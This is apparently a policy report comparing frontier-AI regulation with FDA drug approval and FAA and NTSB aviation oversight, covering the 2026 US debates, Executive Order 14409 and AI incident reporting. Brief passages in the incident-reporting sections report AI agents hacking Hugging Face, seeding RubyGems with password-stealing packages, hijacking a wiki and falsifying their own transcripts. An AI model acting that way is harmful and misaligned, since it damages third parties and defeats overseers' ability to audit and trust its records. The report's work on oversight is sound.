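The second difficulty is that many harms from AI are deeply uncertain. Drug reviewers know that many pills strain the liver, and they can measure the damage and estimate how often it occurs. Reviewers of a frontier model might be able to list a danger but not estimate its probability, and there may be other dangers that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

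Harm from AI can also spread far beyond the user. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the patient, who also gets the benefit and can refuse the treatment. The victims of an AI-assisted ransomware attack may never have used the model. They may also live in a different country from the attacker, so a careful regulator in their own country would not protect them if a foreign one allowed the model.

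Carpenter and Ezell still don't rule out approval. They would find it more plausible if there were standard tests for well-defined risks, if regulators could see both the training and the tests, and if countries shared a minimum set of rules. Reports from the owners of large data centres could help with the second condition, and the high cost of training might keep the number of developers small enough to supervise.

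Carpenter and Ezell expect governments to reach approval regulation for AI by stages, if at all, as the US did with medicines. The 1906 law on medicines let officials remove products from the market but not block them beforehand. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulators could learn in a similar way from lighter duties such as registration and incident reporting. International rules may also tighten over time. European drug regulation used to be looser than American regulation and moved towards it, though many people would have predicted that countries would compete to loosen their rules. Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning by stages works badly if the first disaster is hard to recover from.

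Some of their conditions are closer to being met now than in 2024. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is already testable enough for mandatory review, because a model either exploits a vulnerability or it doesn't. The test result is that clear, but it is a surrogate end point, like blood pressure. Doctors trust blood pressure because decades of research connect lower readings with fewer strokes, and hacking scores don't yet have such research behind them.

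### Approving software changes in advance

The FDA already regulates some AI that changes after it goes on sale. Its list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,451 entries at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology, such as software that looks for signs of disease in scans. The update of 4 September 2026 had 1,614 entries, according to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs. An entry means that the FDA has authorised the device, which is not the case for the ordinary device listing, but the agency warns that the list is incomplete.

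Few of these products went through anything like a drug trial. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that when the list had 1,247 devices, 96% had come through the 510(k) route, which clears a device by comparing it with a product already on sale. HanHan's blood pressure monitors took this route. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none of the authorised devices used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. The FDA's experience with AI is therefore almost entirely with narrow tools.

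A maker normally needs a new FDA decision for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the method it will use to develop and test each one, and the risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can make those changes without asking again. The FDA's final guidance on these plans dates from August 2025.

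For example, a plan for software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might let the maker retrain it on images from new brands of scanner and release the update if it still finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images. The plan wouldn't cover an update that fails this test or one that makes the software detect tumours as well. The plan should also compare each update with the version that the FDA reviewed. If each update were instead allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 95% to 85%.

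This solves only part of the problem for frontier models. A developer could agree in advance that it may correct errors, lower its costs or strengthen its filters, as long as it repeats certain tests and reports the results. That would suit many weekly updates. But developers often update a model to make it more capable in general, and nobody can list beforehand all the abilities it will gain. The tests are also less reliable than testing on a fixed set of X-rays. Suppose a plan allowed any update as long as the new model failed all ten attempts at a simulated network attack. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would still pass about 35% of the time.

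Advance approval also relies on good monitoring afterwards, which is weak even for medical devices. STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) discusses a plan to let some AI devices skip review and rely on checks after sale. It cites a 2024 report by Congress's auditors in which the FDA called its own methods of monitoring the market inadequate. Developers of frontier models have an advantage because they can see how customers use a model on their own servers, but they lose this advantage once they publish the weights.

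### Approving the model or the product built on it

AI Now thinks drug-style approval suits finished applications better than the general models they are built on. An assessor can ask whether a hospital's diagnostic tool works and whom it might hurt, but can't list every use of a general model. For general models, AI Now would at least require documentation of the training data, and it suggests looking at financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

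*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute that draws on interviews with 20 experts, considers general models at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk medical devices, and more novel. It recommends that regulators approve a model before it reaches the market, with a second approval for applications in critical areas. Regulators would also be notified of large training runs, and outside auditors would examine the model.

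The right stage for approval probably depends on the harm. A hospital or a bank can apply for permission to use a tool, and its own regulator will understand the work. Someone planning a cyberattack won't apply for permission, so the last chance to stop that person from getting a dangerous model is when the developer releases it.

AI Now also values the knowledge the FDA creates. Drug companies learned how their products worked partly because they couldn't sell them without evidence, and since 2007 the FDA has had to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs. An AI regulator could produce similar knowledge even if it rarely refused to approve a model. AI Now adds that the FDA weighs benefits against harms, so it can accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill. Testers of frontier models mostly look for danger, and developers seldom claim benefits specific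 enough for anyone to check.

This kind of regulation is expensive. The FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024, roughly 650 times the 2026 budget of the American AI testing centre, although the FDA also covers food, cosmetics and much else. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests charging developers compulsory fees to fund it. AI Now is wary of this because the FDA negotiates with drug companies every five years over how it will use their fees, and reports to them on whether it met its deadlines. A levy fixed by law without such negotiation would avoid most of that problem.

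### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a harmful product or delay a useful one. People can usually see the harm from a wrong approval, as they did in the early 1960s when thalidomide, a drug taken for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in countries that had approved it. The harm from delay is harder to see, because a patient who dies while a good drug awaits approval looks like any other victim of the disease.

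*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an advocacy essay written in response to the 2026 debate, uses beta blockers as its example. The FDA first approved propranolol, one of these heart drugs, in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until the later 1970s. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays. These figures depend on assumptions about how many patients would have taken the drugs and benefited, but the FDA was clearly too slow to approve them.

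There is some evidence that the system guards more against approving useless drugs than against rejecting useful ones. Companies usually design a phase 3 trial so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work, but they accept a 10–20% chance that a useful drug will appear not to work. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials. Requiring two cuts the chance of passing a useless drug to about one in 1,600, but raises the chance of missing a useful one to between 19% and 36%. This balance may be right for a mild condition with good treatments, but it is harder to defend for a fatal disease with none.

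Officials also have their own reasons to be cautious. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide made its reputation and helped it gain new powers, and no agency has grown in that way by approving something quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) points out that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, down from 50 in 2024, while the number in testing had grown. This is weaker evidence, because a count of approvals doesn't show how many of the other drugs deserved to pass.

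The FDA has also become faster under public pressure. In 1988, more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside its headquarters to demand experimental AIDS treatments, and it later created quicker routes for drugs that treat serious diseases. In some fields it now approves most new drugs on surrogate end points.

With AI, by contrast, regulators could easily come under pressure to avoid delay. The most visible losers from a delay are some of the world's richest companies, whose executives can call the president. The future victims of a cyberattack don't know who they are, so they can't lobby anyone.

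The harm from delaying an AI model's release depends heavily on the length of the delay. Most of the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes to develop go on research and trials, although critics compare the whole period with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. Carpenter and Ezell also attribute most of the cost of approval to the experiments, and much less to the agency's decision. A 30-day review would take up a tenth of the life of a model that its developer replaces after ten months, and a 90-day review almost a third.

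### The American debate of May 2026

Mythos brought the comparison with medicines regulation into political debate. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that officials were considering an order under which future models would be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the tests would be compulsory. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon played down the idea.

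The president was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) relays a report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to the president in the hours before the postponement. The leaked draft contained no drug-style approval and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. It provided for voluntary government access to models for 90 days before launch. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut this to 30 days.

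PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported that in early July the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the administration would not require formal licensing. Two weeks later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering an independent body that would vet models with help from industry, much as Finra supervises American stockbrokers.

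A common objection in May was that requiring approval would protect the largest companies. Lyons argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb the costs of approval much more easily than a start-up could. AI Now agrees that the FDA's requirements have reduced competition among drug makers. To address this, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes giving small companies lighter duties and practical help. Governments could also require approval only for models above a threshold of dangerous ability, which few start-ups would reach.

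Exemptions have their own risks. In August the White House planned to leave lower-cost open models out of its voluntary vetting, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). A cheap open model can still be dangerous, and its developer can't recall it. Carpenter and Ezell's analysis also involves a trade-off, since an industry with only a few large developers is easier to supervise.

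Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, adds that foreign developers would carry on regardless and people could download their models. This seriously limits any national system, but it applies equally to the voluntary testing that Castro prefers. Castro also compares approval to censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow. A rule about hacking ability would probably be easier to defend in court than one about what a chatbot may say. Congress would almost certainly have to pass such a rule, because the president has no clear legal authority to make vetting compulsory. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, discussed this problem with Lawfare that month.

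Castro also worries about political misuse. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and a government with a veto could have held up everything the company sold. Just Security replies that a voluntary system can't bind a developer that is reckless or changes its mind. The export controls on Fable that summer also showed that the government could take a model offline without an approval law. Londoño dislikes drug-style approval too, but considers these improvised controls worse, because a regulator acting under a law from Congress would have to publish its reasons and allow an appeal. Political misuse would still be possible, since presidents appoint and can dismiss the head of the FDA, but a company would at least have a written decision to challenge in court.

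## What can be taken from aviation safety?

A medicines regulator's power rests mostly on one decision, whether a company may sell a new drug. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a series of decisions about an airliner, from its design until it leaves service, and a separate agency investigates crashes. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed regulating frontier models in a similar way.

### How the parts fit together

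A manufacturer with a new airliner first needs type certification, which is the FAA's finding that the design meets its safety requirements. The FAA and the manufacturer agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. For failures that would bring the aircraft down, the design has to meet the billion-hour target. Certifying a completely new type usually takes five to nine years.

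The factory needs its own approval, because a manufacturer can build a good design carelessly. The FAA examines how the manufacturer controls its suppliers, inspects parts and corrects mistakes. Each finished aircraft then gets an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely.

If a fault appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every owner of that aircraft type to inspect, repair or stop flying it. In November 2025 the FAA grounded the MD-11, an old cargo jet, days after one lost an engine on take-off and crashed in Kentucky. The agency had lifted the order by June 2026, after a review by Boeing, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB News Updates*.

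The FAA also needs to hear about mistakes that nearly cause a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's. The FAA then asked pilots to report such mistakes, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead. It removes the names before sharing the reports, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

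*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine industries. It finds that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold people responsible for them, because the threat of a fine discourages reporting. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for groups such as air traffic controllers, technicians and flight attendants.

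The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent another, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The manufacturer and the airline supply experts, but the NTSB runs the investigation.

The NTSB can't make the FAA follow its advice. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA. The NTSB called the FAA's responses to 11 of them unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One of the disputed recommendations was to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The NTSB has made similar requests several times in two decades, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's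 *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

### How Boeing checked the 737 MAX for the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every calculation for a new airliner, so it delegates part of the work to some of the manufacturer's employees. They review designs and tests on the FAA's behalf and can declare that a part meets the rules. The manufacturer still pays them, and they know the aircraft much better than an outsider could. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees worked in the unit that did this, and a little over 40 FAA staff oversaw them.

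The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the agency mainly reviewed what had changed. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

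Much of what the FAA knew about MCAS was out of date. Boeing had first described it as software that could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In 2016 its engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speed too. Investigators for the House of Representatives later found that Boeing had not properly updated the safety analysis it gave the FAA, and that important FAA officials did not know about the change. The officials responsible for pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual without knowing how powerful it had become.

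MCAS took its readings from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, so it classed a failure of MCAS as less than catastrophic, and the billion-hour target did not apply. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew this, but the House investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had felt undue pressure.

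In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China and most of Europe had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

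A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any software that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with that employee's work. The FAA must also examine the assumptions behind a new safety-critical feature before delegating checks of that feature. These reforms mostly concerned design, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because factory workers had left out four bolts.

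AI testing centres similarly depend on developers, and the British and American centres lack the FAA's legal power to demand documents. The MAX shows that an honest examiner can approve a design that the manufacturer has since changed. Developers should therefore tell a centre about every significant change made to a model, its tools or its safeguards after testing starts, and show it their bad results in full. A general assurance that the company's own tests found nothing different, like the one OpenAI once gave METR, would not have revealed the test pilot's ten-second reaction time.

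A centre probably cannot avoid delegating some work, but it can choose what to delegate. Developers could run the routine question sets, and the centre could repeat a random sample of them. The centre would keep the tests where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those for biological weapons, and any test of a new ability. It would still need enough experts to know what to ask about, which would be difficult on the American centre's small budget.

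### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic published its proposal eight days after OpenAI published one. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that transparency was the right policy when the dangers were still unclear but is no longer enough. He wants frontier models to go through technical tests and audits "like airplanes", and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any that fall short.

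Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of an AI system, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results when they release a more capable model, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months.

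Developers would run their own tests first. Within six months of the law passing, each would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the unredacted reports and access to the company's most capable models, and would publish a review. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that the industry could pay them from a common fund. A government agency could eventually take over the work.

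The agency could act on any of four grounds:

- the developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator had found that the models, as released, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further covered models until it had fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options for lawmakers and lists ways to limit them, such as requiring the agency to go to court or barring it from acting on its own view of the risk.

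With those limits, the plan is less like type certification than Amodei's comparison suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA is satisfied, whereas the framework doesn't clearly require an outside evaluation before each release. A developer could release a model by default and the agency would step in after a violation, which is closer to a grounding order. If the agency couldn't rely on its own judgement, it would also have had little basis for objecting to an aircraft like the MAX, whose paperwork was complete and whose designated checkers had found it safe.

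OpenAI's plan makes a different compromise. It would require a government evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the model, according to Khan's close reading of the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan also questions the plan to build up private assessors from scratch, because with only about five frontier developers, the government might be able to do the work faster and more independently. The same argument applies to Anthropic's evaluators.

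### Anthropic's interest and its critics

Anthropic has a stake in these rules. It sells the products they would cover, in August it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it has promised the proposal "substantial financial backing". A law it helped to write could burden competitors or prevent a stricter one.

David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser, calls the strategy regulatory capture, meaning that a company uses regulation to keep out its rivals. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the argument between Sacks and Amodei in August. The DMV is the American office that licenses drivers, and it is known for its queues. Sacks predicts that models would wait in long lines for approval while China carried on without such limits, and he objects that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

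Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies, itself included, and favour smaller ones. The revenue and spending thresholds support this, since very few start-ups would reach them. But Khan points out that such requirements in OpenAI's plan would burden a growing company just as it reaches the frontier.

Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates the effect on competition. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow plenty of rules. China also has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Restaurants are a weak comparison, though, because opening one costs far less than training a frontier model. The worry about queues is a good objection to full FAA-style certification but a weaker one to Anthropic's framework, which doesn't make every model wait for a licence.

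Amodei expects AI models to stop being comparable to aircraft at some point. He suggests that governments may need harsher measures if models come to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon. For now, he wants rules designed for the dangers already emerging.

### Why certification is hard to copy

Developers can't yet analyse a model's design as aircraft engineers analyse a wing, so certifying a model would depend mostly on tests. But Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself. These are close to two of the four dangers that Anthropic wants evaluators to assess. An evaluator could still write a thoughtful report on them, but would have to rely on their own judgement because there is no agreed standard.

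AI models also change faster than aircraft, so a five-year certification would outlast several generations of them. Even the shortcut that Boeing used, in which the regulator looks mainly at what has changed, would be risky for a model, because further training can affect abilities that nobody meant to change.

Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators have been studying crashes for about a century. The FAA wrote many of its rules in response to particular accidents. Regulators of frontier models would have to rely much more on guesses about what might go wrong.

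Aviation safety rules also assume that the crew want to land the aircraft safely. Some users of AI models want to cause harm, and will look for weaknesses the designers missed. The comparison therefore works better for an AI agent that exceeds its instructions than for a criminal who asks a model for help.

Grounding would work for some AI models but not others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off every copy within minutes, which is much easier than recalling aircraft from airports around the world. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require developers to keep this ability and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Once people have downloaded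 a model's weights, such an order can't shut down every copy.

### Who has to report an AI incident

Incident reporting doesn't require a pass mark or a theory of how models work, so it may be much easier to adopt than certification. It would also help build the accident record that AI lacks. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has urged Congress to combine tests before release with reports of harm afterwards, because testing alone can't reveal every risk, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

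Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that only China and the EU had adopted rules requiring reports on general-purpose AI. American states have since done the same.

| Where | Status in December 2026 | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | In force since August 2023 | Illegal content | Promptly |
| European Union | Enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incidents involving the largest models | Without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
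| California | In force since January 2026 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York | In force from January 2027 | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours |
| United States (federal) | Bills only | Depends on the bill | 7 days in one bill |

The hard part is defining an incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* questions whether the Act clearly required a report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A hacked website fits none of these well if "property" means physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious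 cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts.

It is also unclear whether the duty applies to a model that a company uses only internally, and an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. In September it did file a report after agents took over a German wiki. Outside researchers had discovered that incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without them, a duty to report would have achieved little, because companies can't report what they don't notice.

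California's law has a higher threshold, requiring a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if it causes death or injury. LawAI prefers a list of observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls, that would trigger a report whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers would also have to report near misses. Aviation learns from these without waiting for crashes, which are far rarer.

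No federal law requires these reports. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, describes a bill that would send them to the Commerce Department. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* gives the deadline as seven days and the maximum penalty as $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a new violation. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create an under secretary of commerce who would receive incident reports, write the rules and license private verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). By Wei and Heim's reasoning, an official with all those powers would hear about little beyond the incidents that companies must disclose.

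A confidential reporting channel like NASA's could operate alongside these duties. An engineer who saw an agent disable a safety control could report it to a neutral body, which would warn other developers. Hiding the source would be harder than in aviation because few companies build frontier models, and the technical details might identify one of them. Companies also fear lawsuits. Eight years after its launch, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, attributes companies' failure to report largely to the risk that admitting harm will create evidence against them. A law could protect the contents of a report while still allowing lawsuits over the incident.

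### An investigator for AI

No country appears to have created an independent public body to investigate AI incidents. When AISI's test agents acted against real people in July, AISI investigated itself. Its report was frank, but the NTSB exists because governments don't want to rely on organisations to investigate themselves frankly. The NTSB's remit includes highways, so it could examine an AI system that crashed a car, but it could not examine one that hacked a company.

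The United States had a partial model in the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and company security experts to study major hacks from 2022 until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. It had no power to compel evidence. In November 2026 members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Three members of the House also released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require incident reports and create emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but they were still asking for comments before drafting the bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). House Democrats have signalled that they will investigate AI companies themselves (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems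 foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Congressional hearings can force disclosures, but they are a poor substitute for an investigation by engineers with access to the evidence.

Someone investigating an AI incident would need something like a flight recorder. LawAI wants California to make developers keep the evidence of an incident for five years. It also wants the state to be able to demand records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. Keeping the logs may not be enough, because some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts. Developers would also have to store at least one copy where no agent could change it.

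The investigator would also need the developer's help to interpret what it found, as the NTSB needs Boeing's. American law makes that help easier to get by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages. Congress could give an AI investigator's reports the same protection.

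## Should the body that tests models also decide on their release?

American aviation law separates investigating crashes from grounding aircraft. The NTSB determines why an aircraft crashed, but grounding others of its type is up to the FAA, which has no say in the NTSB's conclusions. Governments face a similar choice over whether the body that tests AI models should also control their release. The European Union gave testing and enforcement to one office, whereas Britain and the United States set up testers with no authority over release. The United States changed its arrangements so often during 2026 that its experience shows problems with both designs.

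### Why a tester might be better off without power

Developers tell a tester more when it can't punish them. A company is more likely to hand over a model with its safeguards switched off, or to admit that an internal test went badly, if the tester can't use what it learns to stop a launch. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA rather than the FAA for much the same reason.

The power to decide on release can also distort an agency's science. An agency that has approved a model has a reason to play down later evidence against it, because publishing that evidence would mean admitting a mistake. A laboratory that only measures can correct its figures without reversing a decision.

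But a lack of power doesn't guarantee independence, as NIST learned when it was still the National Bureau of Standards. In the early 1950s a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, sold AD-X2, a powder that supposedly revived car batteries. The bureau tested it and found it didn't work, and the Post Office moved to stop Ritchie's sales by mail. In March 1953 the new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin, and complained that the bureau had ignored the market's verdict. Hundreds of staff threatened to resign. Weeks reinstated Astin, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences later confirmed the bureau's results.

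The bureau had no authority over AD-X2, but its measurements cost a businessman money, and its director nearly lost his job over them. The director kept his job partly because outside scientists knew what the bureau had found and could check it.

### Why it might need some

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack, but the simulated network had no defenders, and anyone reading the result needs to know that. The tester's staff understand this limitation best. If the tester and the regulator are separate agencies, the summary that reaches the official in charge may leave out the staff's doubts.

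A tester that can't delay a release also has to accept whatever access the developer gives it. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and couldn't insist on more. A body that can delay a release can wait until it has what it needs, as the FDA does.

ABC News contrasts the testing of AI with the testing of cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data, sets national safety standards and can order recalls. It doesn't approve each new car, because American law lets manufacturers certify their own, so it can test and enforce without making them wait for approval. This works partly because the agency can buy any car from a dealer, whereas a testing body couldn't buy an unreleased AI model.

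### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns defending computer networks, and only Section 3 deals with the release of frontier models.

Section 3 in effect puts three officials in charge: the Treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had 60 days to do the work. They must consult several others, including the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, so NIST can give its opinion but doesn't make the decisions. The order doesn't mention CAISI, the government's centre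 for testing frontier models.

Clause (a) requires a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase clearly covers the threshold, but people disagree about what else it covers. The Federation of American Scientists takes it to include the decision on each model, and Senator Budd's office (2026) the decision on when to share results with developers and researchers.

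Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The 30 days end when the model goes to these partners, so the public release may come considerably later. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered two days would still be acting within the order.

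Clause (c) prevents officials from using Section 3 to create compulsory licences, preclearance or permits for new models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and Section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged.

If the NSA finds that a model can break into well-defended networks by itself, the order sets out no next step. Officials can classify the model as covered and urge the developer to wait, but the developer may release it anyway. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never count as covered, because the process measures only cyber capabilities.

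The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. The order also relies on the agencies' existing funds.

### CAISI from April to August

CAISI was already in difficulty when the president signed the order. In April it got a new director, who lost the job within days, according to ABC News. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to a Commerce Department official cited by Reuters. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

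On 9 June, a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the Journal's report intensified an argument in Washington about who should assess these models.

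Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina who broadly agreed with the order, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He supported its aim of securing critical systems and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that CAISI's published findings help outside researchers and testing organisations, and that its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. CAISI had published its latest DeepSeek evaluation on 1 May. Budd asked the two officials to let the centre work alongside the NSA and to allow it to publish "to the extent possible". The administration could grant this cautious request and still publish very little.

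By early July the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Fable models offline by using export controls on foreign users, which showed that the administration could stop a model without a licensing law. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the government's voluntary policy. A developer might well hesitate to reveal a dangerous ability to officials who can respond by taking its product off the market.

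The episode also weakens the idea that the United States had separated testing from enforcement. NIST, which contains CAISI, and the bureau that administers export controls both belong to the Commerce Department and answer to Lutnick. CAISI couldn't block a model, but the department could, and the department gave outsiders no test result they could use to judge whether it was right to do so.

CAISI lost another director when Chris Fall resigned on or shortly before 21 July, after three months in the job. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

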